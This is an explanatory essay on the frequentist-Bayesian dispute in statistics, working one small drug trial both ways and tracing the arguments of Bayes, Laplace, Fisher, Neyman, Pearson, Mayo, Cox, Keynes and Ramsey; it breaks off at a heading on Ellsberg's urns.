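# The Frequentist–Bayesian Controversy and the Question of What Can Have a Probability

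## What the two schools disagree about

The frequentist–Bayesian controversy is a dispute in statistics over what can have a probability, and therefore over how people should draw conclusions from data. Frequentists hold that a probability describes how often something happens in a long run of repetitions, and they judge a statistical method by how often it errs in repeated use. Bayesians hold that a hypothesis can also have a probability, and that people should revise it when they learn something new, using Bayes' theorem, a formula from elementary probability theory. The dispute is nearly as old as the theorem, which was published in 1763. Efron (2013), in *A 250-Year Argument*, describes the twentieth century as predominantly frequentist, especially in applied work, and the twenty-first as a time of Bayesian revival. Helland, Hjort and Taraldsen (2026), in *Philosophical Foundations of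 Statistics*, remark that the dispute now seems less severe, and less important in practice, than academic papers from before about 2000 would suggest.

The two schools share their mathematics but differ over what "probability" means. Frequentists take probabilities to be frequencies. When a casino owner says that a roulette ball has a 1 in 37 chance of landing on zero, anyone can check the figure by watching the wheel for long enough. When a geologist says that a meteorite probably killed the dinosaurs, there is no frequency to check, because the dinosaurs died out only once. On the frequentist view, the geologist's "probably" therefore can't be given a number. On the Bayesian view it can, because probabilities are degrees of belief. A degree of belief expressed as a number between 0 and 1 is called a credence. People can also have credences about a particular defendant's guilt or the claim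 that AI will one day cause a catastrophe, neither of which has an obvious frequency. Bayesians disagree about where credences come from. Some think that a body of evidence fixes one correct credence for everybody, while others think it leaves room for personal judgement as long as a person's credences are consistent with each other.

Nobody disputes Bayes' theorem itself. For a hypothesis H and data D, it is

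P(H given D) = P(H) × P(D given H) ÷ P(D).

P(H) is the prior, the probability of the hypothesis before considering the data. P(D given H) is the likelihood, the probability of the data if the hypothesis is true. The posterior, the probability of the hypothesis given the data, is the prior times the likelihood, divided by the overall probability of the data. In a comparison of two hypotheses, the divisor cancels, so the posterior odds equal the prior odds times the ratio of the likelihoods.

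Efron illustrates Bayes' rule with a physicist who learned from a sonogram that she was expecting twin boys and asked him how likely they were to be identical. Her doctor had told her that a third of twin births are identical, so the prior odds were 1 to 2. Identical twins are always the same sex and fraternal twins only half the time, so the scan result was twice as probable if the twins were identical. Multiplying the prior odds by two gives even odds. A frequentist can accept every step, because the prior is itself a frequency, presumably from a large number of recorded births. Efron thinks Bayes' rule would cause no controversy if statisticians always had such priors, but they also use it without them. If the doctor had given no figure, someone who treated ignorance as even odds would have concluded from the same scan that the probability of identical twins was two thirds, and it is fair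 to ask what justifies that answer.

### One small trial, worked both ways

Suppose twelve patients take a new drug and nine improve. The null hypothesis, the claim that the trial tests, is that each patient independently had a 50% chance of improving.

A frequentist asks how surprising the result would be if the null hypothesis were true. Twelve patients, each of whom either improves or does not, can produce 2¹² = 4,096 patterns, all equally likely under the null hypothesis. Exactly nine patients improve in 220 of these patterns, ten in 66, eleven in 12, and all twelve in one. So 299 patterns are at least as favourable to the drug as the one that occurred, and 299/4096 is about 0.073. This is the p-value, the probability of data at least as extreme as those observed if the null hypothesis is true. It is one-sided because it counts only results in the drug's favour; adding the equally lopsided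 results against the drug would double it. It also assumes that the researchers had decided on twelve patients beforehand, and a different rule for ending the trial could change it.

A Bayesian starts with a prior for the unknown improvement rate, θ, which could lie anywhere between 0 and 1. The simplest choice is a uniform prior, which gives equal probability to intervals of equal length. The likelihood of θ is 220 × θ⁹ × (1−θ)³, where the data stay fixed at nine successes and three failures while θ varies. It peaks at θ = 0.75, where the observed result is 4.8 times as probable as it is at 0.5. Because the prior is flat, the posterior is the likelihood rescaled so that the area under the curve equals one. This gives 2,860 × θ⁹ × (1−θ)³, the Beta(10,4) distribution. The area above 0.5 is about 0.954, which is the probability, given this prior, that the true rate exceeds 50%, and a different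 prior would change that figure.

The figures 0.073 and 0.95 are answers to different questions, so comparing them cannot show which school is right. The p-value, 0.073, is a probability of data, calculated by assuming that the null hypothesis is true, and it covers results that did not occur, such as eleven improvements out of twelve. The posterior probability, 0.95, is about the rate, given the nine improvements observed. People often misread 0.073 as the probability that the drug is useless. The closest Bayesian equivalent is the probability that the rate is 50% or lower, which is 0.046.

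Even 0.046 is not the probability of the null hypothesis, which was that the rate is *exactly* 50%. A uniform prior spreads its probability over a continuum, so any single value has a probability of zero, and no data could make the null hypothesis probable. To test it, a Bayesian can compare two hypotheses by their Bayes factor, the ratio of the probabilities of the data under each. Under the null hypothesis, nine out of twelve has a probability of 220/4096, or 0.054. Under the rival hypothesis that θ could be anything, with a uniform prior, the probability is 1/13, or 0.077. The Bayes factor is therefore about 1.4 in favour of the rival, which is very weak evidence. A person who began with even odds would still give the null hypothesis a probability of 41%.

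So the same trial gives a posterior probability of 95% that the rate is above one half and 41% that it is exactly one half. Both calculations are correct. The first compares rates above one half with rates below it, and nine out of twelve favours the higher ones. The second compares one half with all other rates together, many of which, such as 10% or 99%, fit the data far worse than one half does. A Bayesian therefore has to choose which hypotheses to compare before applying the theorem.

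The two schools' intervals differ in meaning in the same way. A frequentist reports a confidence interval, which comes from a procedure that covers the true value in at least a stated share of repetitions, whatever that value is. When nine of twelve patients improve, one standard 95% interval for the improvement rate runs from 0.43 to 0.95. If the true rate were at the lower end, nine or more patients would improve in only 2.5% of trials, and if it were at the upper end, nine or fewer would improve in only 2.5%. The 95% describes the procedure, and this particular interval either contains the true rate or does not. A Bayesian reports a credible interval, which contains the true value with a stated posterior probability. The middle 95% of the Beta(10,4) curve runs from 0.46 to 0.91, and anyone who accepts the prior can say that the rate lies inside with 95% probability.

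Sometimes the two intervals are almost identical. Efron uses the marks of 22 students in two tests to estimate how strongly such marks are correlated in general. The 90% confidence interval is 0.164 to 0.717, and a Bayesian analysis with a standard "uninformative" prior gives 0.164 to 0.718. The two intervals still mean different things. According to Helland and colleagues, frequentist statistics estimates the uncertainty of the measuring procedure, while Bayesian statistics gives the uncertainty of the thing measured. They conclude that the approaches do not contradict each other. That seems right about what the numbers mean, but the schools have actually fought over which of them a doctor should act on, and this conclusion doesn't settle that.

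### Inverse probability before 1920

Thomas Bayes would have recognized the Bayesian half of the example. He was an English nonconformist minister who died in 1761, and his friend Richard Price sent his paper, *An Essay towards solving a Problem in the Doctrine of Chances*, to the Royal Society two years later. In it, Bayes asks for the chance that an event's probability lies between two given limits, when all anyone knows is how many times the event has happened and failed to happen. For nine successes, three failures and limits of 0.5 and 1, the essay's first rule gives 0.954.

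Bayes reached his rule by imagining a level square table. A ball is thrown so that it is equally likely to stop anywhere, and a line is drawn through the point where it rests. Someone then throws another ball *n* times and counts how often it stops on one side of the line. The first throw fixes the probability that the second ball stops on that side, and this probability is equally likely to fall in any interval of a given length. One can then infer from the count alone where the line probably is.

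For the table this is ordinary probability theory. The contentious step comes in a note, the Scholium, where Bayes extends the rule to any event about which "we absolutely know nothing". In *n* throws at the table, before the line is drawn, every number of successes from 0 to *n* is equally likely. The 1/13 above comes from this, since twelve patients give thirteen possible counts. Bayes argues that we likewise have no reason to expect one count more than another for a wholly unknown event, so we may treat it as we treat the table. According to Price's covering letter, Bayes at first assumed equal chances for equal intervals, then realized that others might not find this reasonable, and moved his reasons into the Scholium to keep anything disputable out of the mathematics.

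Bayes also avoided saying what probability is by defining it through the value of an expectation. If a claim that pays £100 if some event happens is worth £30, the event's probability is 0.3. Price explains that Bayes wanted to cut off all dispute about the meaning of the word, and that the definition covers past facts as well as future events. It therefore applies to both the dinosaurs and the roulette wheel.

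The method spread through the work of Pierre-Simon Laplace, the French mathematician and astronomer, who came to it independently. Fienberg (2006), in *When Did Bayesian Inference Become “Bayesian”?*, traces its influence to a 1774 paper by Laplace, which took the posterior to be proportional to the likelihood and so, in modern terms, assumed a uniform prior. Laplace justified this more explicitly than Bayes had, arguing that we should treat all values as equally probable when we have no reason to favour one over another. Nineteenth-century writers called the method "inverse probability" because it works backwards from effects to causes. The English logician and economist Jevons, in *The Principles of Science*, contrasted it with the direct use of probability theory, which is to work out what events to expect from known conditions.

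Objections grew from the 1830s onwards. Fienberg reports that between 1837 and 1843 at least six authors, writing in three languages and apparently unaware of one another, distinguished the probabilities of things from the probabilities of our beliefs about them. One of them, the French mathematician Antoine Augustin Cournot, sharply criticised Laplace's treatment of causes. Later in the century the logicians George Boole and John Venn and the mathematician George Chrystal argued that the inverse method did not fit with objective probabilities, and they attacked its use of uniform priors. Venn, in *The Logic of Chance*, tied probability to frequencies in long series of events. Boole, however, called it "expectation founded upon partial knowledge" in an 1854 passage reproduced by Today in Science History, which is much closer to a degree of belief.

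The arguments of Boole, Venn and Chrystal had less effect than Ronald Fisher later claimed. Fisher, the British statistician who did most to displace inverse probability, credited them with its decline. Zabell (1989), in *R. A. Fisher on the History of Inverse Probability*, examined the writings of the period and found that inverse methods, at least in modified form, remained theoretically respectable until the 1920s, when first Fisher and then Jerzy Neyman eclipsed them. Fienberg plausibly suggests that this took so long because practising statisticians had no systematic frequentist method to use instead. Inverse probability was still part of the subject when Fisher began to study it at Cambridge in 1909.

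### Where the names came from

None of these people called themselves Bayesians or frequentists. The earliest use of "frequentist" that Fienberg found in the main English-language statistical journals is in a 1936 article by the philosopher Ernest Nagel, mostly about the meaning of probability. "Bayesian" first appears in print in 1950, in introductions that Fisher, an opponent of the Bayesian approach, wrote for reprints of his own papers. He used the word disparagingly. During the following decade, a group of statisticians around Leonard Savage in Chicago and another around Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer at the Harvard Business School adopted it to describe their own position. "Frequentist" became common as a name for statistical methods only after that, when Bayesians used it for methods other than their own. "Bayes factor" dates from 1958, when the British statistician I. J. Good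 used it for a quantity that he had earlier, at Alan Turing's suggestion, called just a "factor".

### What a number must rest on

Fisher (1930), in *Inverse probability*, proposed an explanation for why the inverse method had seemed natural for so long. People saw that probability expresses some uncertain judgements exactly, and concluded that it must also be able to express judgements about causes and hypotheses, which are uncertain too. Fisher regarded that conclusion as an assumption. Bayesians think that it is correct and that one can argue for it.

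The two schools disagree about what a number must be based on to count as evidence for or against a claim. In the drug trial, a frequentist accepts the 0.073 because it follows from the null hypothesis and the design of the trial, and does not depend on anyone's opinion of the drug. The frequentist objects that the 0.95 depends on a uniform prior that no observation supports, so a sceptic who never held that prior need not accept the result. A Bayesian replies that the doctor wants to know whether the drug works, and that 0.073 is neither the probability that it works nor the probability that it doesn't. The Bayesian adds that anyone deciding whether to prescribe the drug must weigh the trial against what they believed before, whether or not they write the prior down.

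The disagreement is less serious when the question is about a drug, because researchers can always run a larger trial. It is more serious when a claim concerns something that will happen once or not at all. By frequentist standards, there may then be no acceptable probability to give, while Bayesian standards always allow one, even with almost no evidence.

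## The frequentist case

Fisher's objection to inverse probability rests on his definition of probability. In *On the Mathematical Foundations of Theoretical Statistics*, Fisher (1922) defined a probability as the share of a hypothetical infinite population that has some property. A 1 in 6 chance of throwing a five means that exactly one sixth of an infinite number of throws, with the die in its original condition, would be fives. The population is imaginary, so it doesn't matter that a real die would wear out. The twelve patients in the drug trial are likewise a sample from an imaginary population of patients treated under the same conditions, and the improvement rate θ is a fact about that population. To give θ itself a probability, we would need many such populations with different rates, and we would have to know how often each rate occurred. Fisher wrote that "we can know nothing whatever"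 about those frequencies.

Bayes filled this gap by assuming that every rate was equally likely. Fisher showed that the assumption depends on the scale of measurement. We can replace the rate θ with an angle φ, where sin φ = 2θ − 1, so that rates of 0, 0.5 and 1 become angles of −90°, 0° and 90°. Someone who knows nothing about the rate knows nothing about the angle either, and has as much reason to treat all angles as equally likely. That choice gives extreme rates more prior probability. In the drug trial it raises the posterior probability that the rate exceeds one half from 0.954 to 0.961, so the same ignorance leads to two answers. The difference is small here, but after a trial with a single patient, who improved, the two probabilities would be 0.75 and 0.82.

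Fisher found the same fault in using the inverse method to compare separate hypotheses. If X and Y could each explain a result, the method initially gives them equal probability. But someone can divide X into two versions that differ in some irrelevant way, count three possibilities instead of two, and so double the odds on X.

Fisher admitted that he had once relied on inverse probability, in his first account of maximum likelihood. This method picks the value of θ that makes the observed data most probable, which is 0.75 in the drug trial. It picks the equivalent value if we express θ as an angle. In 1922 he kept the method but changed its justification. He introduced "likelihood" as a technical term so that nobody would mistake the likelihood of θ for its probability. We can't add up likelihoods to find the probability that θ lies in some range, and Fisher concluded that we can learn nothing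 about that probability from a sample.

He still needed a way to argue from data against a hypothesis, so he used the p-value. In his 1925 handbook, *Statistical Methods for Research Workers*, he rejected inverse probability entirely and suggested 1 in 20 as a convenient limit for calling a result significant. Mayo and Cox explain in *Frequentist statistics as a theory of inductive inference* (2006) that a small p-value means that the null hypothesis is false, that the test rests on a faulty assumption, or that chance produced an extreme result. Good experimental design makes a faulty assumption less likely, and the smaller the p-value, the harder it is to attribute the result to chance. A small p-value is therefore evidence against the null hypothesis, but a large one does not establish it, since other hypotheses may fit the data equally well. By this standard, the drug trial's p-value of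 0.073 is weak evidence that the drug works.

### Neyman and Pearson's rules of behaviour

Jerzy Neyman, a Polish mathematician, and Egon Pearson, a statistician at University College London, doubted that this reasoning could show anything about a particular hypothesis. They used an example from the French mathematician Joseph Bertrand, who asked whether stars that look close together form a real group or only appear to by chance. They argued that an arrangement's improbability under chance is not by itself evidence of another cause, because any exact arrangement is extremely improbable. Neyman and Pearson (1933), in *On the Problem of the most Efficient Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, therefore gave up hope of knowing whether each separate hypothesis is true and proposed looking instead for "rules to govern our behaviour" that would keep people from being wrong too often in the long run.

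Such a rule specifies, before the data arrive, which results will lead the researcher to reject the null hypothesis. A researcher who follows it can reject a true null hypothesis (a type I error) or accept a false one (a type II error). Neyman and Pearson compared these errors to convicting an innocent person and acquitting a guilty one. They wrote that mathematics can show how to control the two risks, but the investigator has to decide how to balance them.

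Suppose the researchers in the drug trial will tolerate a type I error rate of at most 5%. They can't reject the null hypothesis whenever nine or more patients improve, because that would happen in 7.3% of trials of a drug with a 50% improvement rate. Ten or more would improve in only 79 of the 4,096 patterns, or 1.9%, so they could use ten as the cut-off. However, two or fewer would improve just as often, and nobody would use results that bad to identify an effective drug. The two rules are equally good if we consider only the null hypothesis, so we have to specify an alternative hypothesis to explain why one is better. If the drug's improvement rate is 75%, ten or more patients will improve in 39% of trials, and two or fewer in about one trial in 27,000.

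The 39% is the test's power against this alternative, the probability that the researchers will reject the null hypothesis if the alternative is true. The type II error rate is the remaining 61%. With twelve patients, the researchers are more likely to miss a drug that helps three quarters of patients than to detect it. Nine patients improved in the actual trial, so the researchers would not reject the null hypothesis, but they would have little reason to conclude that the drug is useless. They could have calculated the power beforehand and planned a larger trial. With thirty patients and a cut-off of twenty improvements, the type I error rate is 4.9% and the type II error rate is 10.6%.

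Neyman and Pearson also proved how to find the most powerful test for a given type I error rate. Each possible result has a ratio, which is its probability under the alternative divided by its probability under the null hypothesis. The rejection set is built from the results with the highest ratios, added in order until the type I error rate reaches its limit. In the drug trial, each extra improvement triples the ratio, so the set starts with twelve improvements and works downwards. No other set with the same type I error rate has more power, because swapping some of these results for others with the same total probability under the null hypothesis brings in lower ratios, and so a lower total probability under the alternative.

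The order is the same for every alternative rate above 50%, so the researchers don't need to guess how good the drug is. Neyman and Pearson add that in such cases, even exact prior probabilities for the alternatives would not yield a better test. A prior for the null hypothesis could still affect how strict the cut-off should be, but they left that choice to the investigator.

The theory showed that some ordinary practice was wasteful. In one of Neyman and Pearson's examples, a researcher who knows a population's mean uses five observations to test whether the population varies more than the null hypothesis allows, with a type I error rate of 1%. If the true standard deviation is twice the assumed one, a test that measures variation around the known mean misses the difference 42% of the time. A test that uses the sample's own mean misses it 49% of the time, and Neyman and Pearson thought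 that people had probably often used it anyway. Lehmann (1994), in *Jerzy Neyman*, credits Neyman with a new approach of deriving the best procedures as solutions to clearly stated mathematical problems, which dominated theoretical statistics in the following decades.

### Why a computed interval has no probability

Neyman (1937), in *Outline of a Theory of Statistical Estimation*, applied the same thinking to estimates. He distinguished a random variable, whose value depends on the outcome of a random experiment, from a constant that we happen not to know. The thousandth decimal of π, which he did not know, was a constant, and so was the average income of Londoners in 1935. The probability that this income lay between £100 and £300 was therefore either zero or one, and the only way to learn which was to find out the income.

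Neyman called Bayes' theorem a theoretically perfect solution when the unknown quantity is a random variable with a known distribution, but he thought such cases exceptional. He did not claim that his own theory of probability was the only legitimate one. In the theory of Harold Jeffreys, the Cambridge geophysicist who had argued with Fisher over priors, a statement about the Londoners' income could have a probability of, say, 0.8. Neyman compared the two theories to Euclidean and non-Euclidean geometry, each legitimate if it is consistent. Jeffreys communicated Neyman's paper to the Royal Society.

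Under Neyman's theory, the ends of a confidence interval are random before the data arrive, because they depend on the sample. A statistician who always uses 99% confidence procedures will be correct about 99% of the time, even if every problem is different. But once the statistician has calculated an interval, say from 1 to 2, nothing random remains. Neyman thought it obvious that the true value does not then have a 99% probability of lying between 1 and 2.

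He compared the statistician to someone who runs a roulette table and knows how often the bank will win, however the gamblers bet. Learning that the ball has stopped at number 1 does not help this person guess where the gamblers put their money. The bets stand for the unknown constant and the ball for the sample. The statistician can know the long-run frequency of wins, but that frequency does not describe any particular bet.

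Some unusual intervals strongly support Neyman's conclusion. Mayo and Cox point out that a confidence procedure can return an interval containing every possible value, or one containing none. The first certainly contains the true value and the second certainly doesn't, yet both can come from a procedure that is right 95% of the time. Mayo and Cox accept these results. They treat a confidence interval as the set of values that a test would not reject at the chosen level, so an empty interval means that the data are inconsistent with every value the model allows. A Bayesian would reply that the procedure's 95% success rate is of no use to a scientist who has obtained an empty interval.

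### Where Fisher and Neyman disagreed

Fisher had published limits of a similar kind in 1930, but he gave them a different meaning. He called his reasoning the fiducial argument, and *Fisher's “Inverse Probability” of 1930* (Aldrich, 2000) traces it to his earlier work. If a scale's readings vary normally around the true weight with a standard deviation of 1 gram, the true weight is more than the reading minus 1.645 grams in 95% of weighings. For a reading of 50 grams, Fisher's fiducial 5% limit is 48.4 grams. Repeating the calculation for other percentages gives a distribution for the true weight without any prior.

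Fisher hoped he had found a probability for this particular weight, but Neyman thought that was impossible. Mayo's post *Can't Take the Fiducial Out of Fisher* (2019) quotes an account by Cox that is closer to Neyman's. Cox treats such a limit as one of a hypothetical long run of statements, 95% of which will be true.

Fisher's tests also differed from Neyman and Pearson's. Fisher tested one exact hypothesis, usually without stating an alternative, and the result was a p-value for scientists to weigh along with whatever else they knew. In Neyman and Pearson's theory, researchers specify the alternatives and fix the cut-off in advance, and the result is a decision. The null hypothesis can be a range, such as "the rate is 50% or lower". In the drug trial, Fisher could have called nine improvements weak evidence for the drug and six no evidence. Under Neyman and Pearson's rule, both results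 lead to the same decision because both fall below the cut-off of ten.

In his 1955 paper *Statistical Methods and Scientific Induction*, Fisher complained that rules for accepting and rejecting hypotheses belong in a factory that inspects batches of goods. The factory's decisions are final, whereas scientists draw provisional conclusions. Neyman had probably worsened relations with Fisher in 1937 by crediting the idea of maximum likelihood to Karl Pearson, Egon's father and Fisher's old opponent, though he acknowledged that Fisher had invented the word "likelihood" and promoted the method's general use.

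Neyman and Pearson were less mechanical than Fisher's complaint suggests. In their 1933 paper, an investigator may "remain in doubt", and Egon Pearson later distanced himself from a narrowly behavioural reading of their tests. They also did not prescribe a universal 5% level. According to Mayo and Cox, both men thought the choice of error rates should depend on the problem. Neyman (1977) quoted a critic who called fixed levels of 1% or 5% untenable, and complained that this critic sometimes misrepresented him.

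### Severe tests

Neyman also came close to saying when a test gives evidence. Mayo and Cox report his warning that it is "dangerous" to treat a hypothesis as confirmed because a test failed to reject it, if the test had little chance of detecting an important error in the hypothesis. He thought the situation was radically different if the test had a good chance of detecting such an error. Mayo and Cox generalize this remark. They hold that data are strong evidence against a null hypothesis only if the test would very probably have produced a result that fitted the hypothesis better if it were true. Likewise, data are evidence that a given departure from the null hypothesis is absent only if the test would very probably have produced a result that fitted the null hypothesis worse if that departure were present. Mayo says that a claim that meets this standard has passed a severe test.

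The severity of a test depends on the claim as well as the data. The drug trial gives poor evidence that the improvement rate is below 75%. If the rate were 75%, more than nine patients would have improved in only 39% of trials, so the researchers could easily have seen nine or fewer anyway. The same trial gives good evidence that the rate is below 95%, because at that rate more than nine would have improved in 98% of trials.

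On this view, a result can even support a null hypothesis. Some rivals to Einstein's general theory of relativity predicted that the Earth and the Moon would fall towards the Sun at slightly different rates, while Einstein's theory predicted no difference. Between 1969 and 1975, physicists timed signals to the Moon and back and found no difference. Their measurements were sensitive enough to detect the one the rivals predicted, so Mayo and Cox count the result as good evidence that this difference does not exist, though not as evidence for everything else in Einstein's theory.

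Mayo and Cox use the same principle to explain why it matters how a researcher found a result. Suppose someone runs twenty independent tests and reports only the smallest p-value, which is 0.05. Even if none of the twenty effects is real, the chance of at least one p-value that low is about 64%. A behavioural frequentist would object that people who do this will often announce false discoveries. Mayo and Cox object that the search was bad at separating a real effect from chance in this particular case. Frequentists also care about stopping rules because these can change how easily a test can produce a misleading result.

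Running many tests and picking out one result is sometimes legitimate, though. Suppose the police check people in a DNA database one by one until someone matches a sample from a crime, using a test that very rarely gives a false match or misses a true one. Each person they rule out slightly strengthens the case against the one who matches, because they already know that somebody left the sample, whereas in the twenty tests there may have been no effect to find.

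Frequentists still disagree about terminology. Rovetta (2026), in *Statistical Compatibility, Refutational Information, and Acceptability*, treats the p-value as a measure of how compatible the data are with a whole model, including its assumptions about measurement and randomness. He also compares p-values to runs of heads in coin tosses. A p-value of 0.073 is slightly less surprising than four heads in four tosses of a fair coin, which has a probability of 0.0625. Whether to keep using the model is a separate judgement that depends on outside knowledge and the consequences of a mistake. Rovetta is closer to Fisher than to Neyman in preferring a graded measure to a verdict, and like Neyman he gives the hypothesis no probability.

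### This hypothesis or the long run

These frequentists agree that a number is evidence only if the method behind it has known error rates. A confidence level meets this standard if the model is right, but a posterior probability based on an invented prior does not. Neyman pointed out that if we collected many experiments that produced the same data, the true value would not necessarily lie in the 95% posterior interval in 95% of them.

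The main objection is that scientists want to know about the hypothesis in front of them. A doctor wants to know whether this drug works, and how often researchers using the same kind of test will be wrong about other drugs seems beside the point. In 1933 Neyman and Pearson in effect agreed, saying that the doctor cannot learn from a test whether this drug works.

Mayo and Cox have a better reply. They argue that a significance test is a measuring instrument, like a scale. Suppose a man weighs himself at the beginning and end of a month on several reliable scales, and none of them shows a change. He concludes that he has gained no weight, or at least too little for the scales to detect. He concludes this because these scales would have shown a gain if there had been one, not because he will seldom be wrong over a lifetime of weighing. The scales' past performance is evidence of what they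 can detect, and he uses it to learn about his weight now.

This answers the charge that error rates concern only the long run, provided that, as Mayo and Cox themselves require, the long-run calculation is as relevant as possible to the case at hand. For example, if a scale is reliable on average but sticks in damp weather, its average performance is a poor guide on a damp day.

The reply does not give the doctor a probability that the drug works, and sometimes she needs one. Suppose one new drug in a hundred helps 75% of patients and the other ninety-nine do no better than the null rate of 50%. If researchers put 10,000 such drugs through the thirty-patient test, about 89 of the 100 good drugs will pass, but so will about 489 of the 9,900 useless ones. Only about 15% of the drugs that pass are good, although each has passed a test that a useless drug would fail 95% of the time. As with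 the twins, a frequentist can accept this calculation because the prior is a frequency. Where there is no such frequency, a frequentist will say how severely researchers have tested the drug but will decline to give a probability that it works.

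## Keynes's case that some probabilities have no number

The economist John Maynard Keynes agreed with Bayesians that a hypothesis can have a probability even when there is no frequency to check. But he thought that many of these probabilities have no number, and that sometimes we can't say which of two is greater.

In *A Treatise on Probability*, Keynes (1921) treated probability as a logical relation between evidence and a conclusion. Logicians had mostly studied evidence that proves its conclusion, and Keynes wanted a logic that also covered weaker support, such as Darwin's evidence for natural selection. He compared probability to distance. A statement is probable only relative to certain evidence, just as a town is three miles away only relative to some other place. When we learn something new, the statement has a new probability relative to the larger body of evidence, but the old probability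 was not a mistake. People who know different things can therefore reach different probabilities, but Keynes thought that logic, not opinion, determines how strongly a given body of evidence supports a conclusion.

### What nobody can measure or rank

Keynes accepted numerical probabilities where we can divide the possibilities into equally probable alternatives, as with dice. To find such alternatives, he used Laplace's rule that possibilities are equally probable when we have no reason to favour one over another, and named it the Principle of Indifference. He added conditions because the unrestricted rule leads to contradictions.

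Keynes did not accept insurance as a counterexample, although insurers will put a price on almost any risk. He argued that a premium shows only that the underwriter thinks the risk is smaller than the premium. In August 1912, Lloyd's of London quoted 60% to insure against Woodrow Wilson winning the American presidential election, 30% against Taft and 20% against Roosevelt. The rates add up to 110%, so a broker who sold equal amounts of all three policies would make 10% whichever candidate won. Rates for the *Waratah*, a ship that had disappeared off South Africa, moved between 75% and 83%. They rose when searchers found wreckage, and fell when people remembered that another ship had once drifted for two months and survived. Keynes did not believe that reason could pick out one of these figures as correct.

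Keynes found the same difficulty in a lawsuit over a newspaper beauty contest. Fifty finalists competed for twelve prizes, and one of them sued because the organiser had not given her a fair opportunity to attend the final selection. An appeal judge put the average chance at about one in four. But she had come top in her district, which improved her chance by an amount nobody could state, and the final choice depended on one man's taste. Keynes pointed out that the court could get a number only by ignoring some of the evidence.

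We can rank some probabilities without measuring them. For example, it is more probable that Caesar invaded Britain than that Romulus founded Rome, because only tradition supports the story of Romulus. But suppose three sets of experiments support three different generalisations. One set is the largest, another varies the conditions most carefully, and the third supports the broadest generalisation. Keynes thought the question of which generalisation is most probable had no answer. Similarly, if the barometer is high but the clouds are black, rain may be neither more likely than not, nor less likely than not, nor as likely as not. He advised people to then take the umbrella or leave it on a whim, without wasting time on debate.

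### Ramsey's objections

The philosopher C. D. Broad (1922) reviewed the *Treatise* and was "substantially in agreement" with it. Frank Ramsey (1922), a Cambridge undergraduate, objected in *Mr Keynes on Probability* that all probabilities might have numbers, even if we are too poor at logic to find them. Keynes admitted that people can misjudge how strongly evidence supports a conclusion, but he limited probability to relations that human minds can grasp. Ramsey compared him to a surveyor who is afraid of making errors and so declares that heights are relative to surveyors' instruments. When this surveyor comes to a mountain hidden in mist, he gives it a "non-numerical height" because he can't see whether it is taller than the others.

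This is a good objection to making probability depend on human powers, which fits badly with Keynes's claim that probability is objective. But it does not show that every probability has a number. We believe the hidden mountain has a height because we know how to measure it when the mist clears. Keynes complained that nobody had suggested even an impractical method for measuring probabilities in general. Ramsey later tried to supply one by measuring people's beliefs through the bets they would accept. In 1922 he thought some pairs of statements have no probability relation. For example, "Napoleon was a great general" gives no probability to "my carpet is blue".

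Ramsey also showed that Keynes had not repaired the Principle of Indifference. Suppose we know only that a substance's density lies between 1 and 3. Under Keynes's conditions, we can split this range into two equal intervals, so the probability that the density is below 2 is one half. The specific volume is 1 divided by the density, so it lies between 1/3 and 1. We can split that range equally too, at 2/3. This corresponds to a density of 1.5, so the probability that the density is below 1.5 is also one half. Both results can be true only if the density has no chance of lying between 1.5 and 2, which is absurd. Keynes knew of this contradiction, which resembles Fisher's example of the rate and the angle, but his conditions did not prevent it. Ramsey proposed using the principle only for a finite number of basic alternatives, as with dice and cards.

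In a 1933 essay on Ramsey, Keynes wrote, "So far I yield to Ramsey – I think he is right." Historians disagree about how much he was conceding. According to *Ramsey and Keynes revisited* (Gerrard, 2023), Bateman thinks Keynes came to accept probabilities as subjective degrees of belief. Carabelli calls the remark lip service, and O'Donnell thinks Keynes granted only that Ramsey's results follow from Ramsey's axioms. Runde and Davis hold that Keynes stopped regarding probabilities as logical relations but still believed that many have no number. Gerrard thinks Ramsey's main influence was to move Keynes towards pragmatism, the philosophy that explains beliefs by the actions they lead to.

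Keynes's later economics fits Runde and Davis's reading well. In *The General Theory of Employment*, Keynes (1937) wrote that roulette is not uncertain in his sense and that the weather is only moderately uncertain. But he saw no scientific basis for calculating a probability for a European war or for the rate of interest twenty years ahead. "We simply do not know," he wrote. People still have to act, he added, and they behave as if they had done the calculation. They assume that the present is a good guide to the future, that current prices already reflect what will happen, and that the majority is probably better informed than they are. Because these habits rest on so little, people can abandon them suddenly, which Keynes used to explain why investment fluctuates so much. He describes how people cope without a probability but does not say what they ought to do.

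### How much evidence a number rests on

Keynes thought that a probability, even one with a number, depends on the balance between favourable and unfavourable evidence and does not show how much evidence there is. He called the total amount of relevant evidence "weight". New relevant evidence may raise the probability, lower it or leave it unchanged, but in Keynes's view it always adds weight.

Suppose an urn holds a very large number of white and black balls in an unknown proportion. Before anyone draws a ball, we have no more reason to expect white than black, so we give white a probability of 0.5. We then draw 1,000 balls, and 500 are white. The probability that the next ball is white is still 0.5, but it rests on much more evidence. *Imprecise Probability and the Measurement of Keynes's “Weight of Arguments”* (Peden, 2018) recounts how the American philosopher C. S. Peirce had made the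 same point by comparing samples of 2 and 1,000 beans from a bag.

A Bayesian can reply that weight appears in how far a credence would move on new data, so a single credence doesn't have to show it. With a uniform prior for the proportion of white balls, drawing one white ball from the untested urn raises the probability that the next ball is white from 0.5 to 0.667. After the 1,000 draws, one more white ball raises it only from 0.5 to 0.5005.

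This difference can matter in practice. Suppose we win £100 if we correctly guess the colour of the next ball. The guess is worth £50 on average both before and after the 1,000 draws. But if we can see one ball first and then guess the colour of the next, the guess is worth £66.67 with the untested urn and £50.05 after the 1,000 draws. So seeing the extra ball is worth £16.67 in the first case and 5p in the second. Keynes could find no principle for deciding when to stop collecting evidence and act. This kind of calculation helps, because a Bayesian would stop when the expected improvement in the decision is worth less than the time and money needed to collect more evidence. Keynes was not sure that weight had much practical significance.

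The political scientist Jeffrey Friedman and the economist Richard Zeckhauser applied a similar idea to intelligence reports in 2018. They argued that when analysts state their "confidence" in an estimate, they may mean how reliable their evidence is, how widely reasonable people could disagree, or how much the estimate might change with new information. In their survey experiment, each of the three affected national security professionals' views of high-stakes decisions differently. An official who learns that an estimate could soon change has a reason to wait if delay would do little harm. The UN climate panel also reports confidence separately from probability.

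The philosopher James Joyce, who in 2005 distinguished the balance of evidence from its weight, likewise argued that greater weight tends to make credences more stable. But a stable credence does not always rest on much evidence. A stubborn person could begin with a prior as concentrated around one half as our distribution is after 1,000 draws. One white ball would then move her credence as little as it moves ours, although she had seen no earlier draws. The Bayesian reply therefore works only if people's priors were reasonable, which we can't tell from how stable their credences are.

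### Ellsberg's urns and ranges of probability

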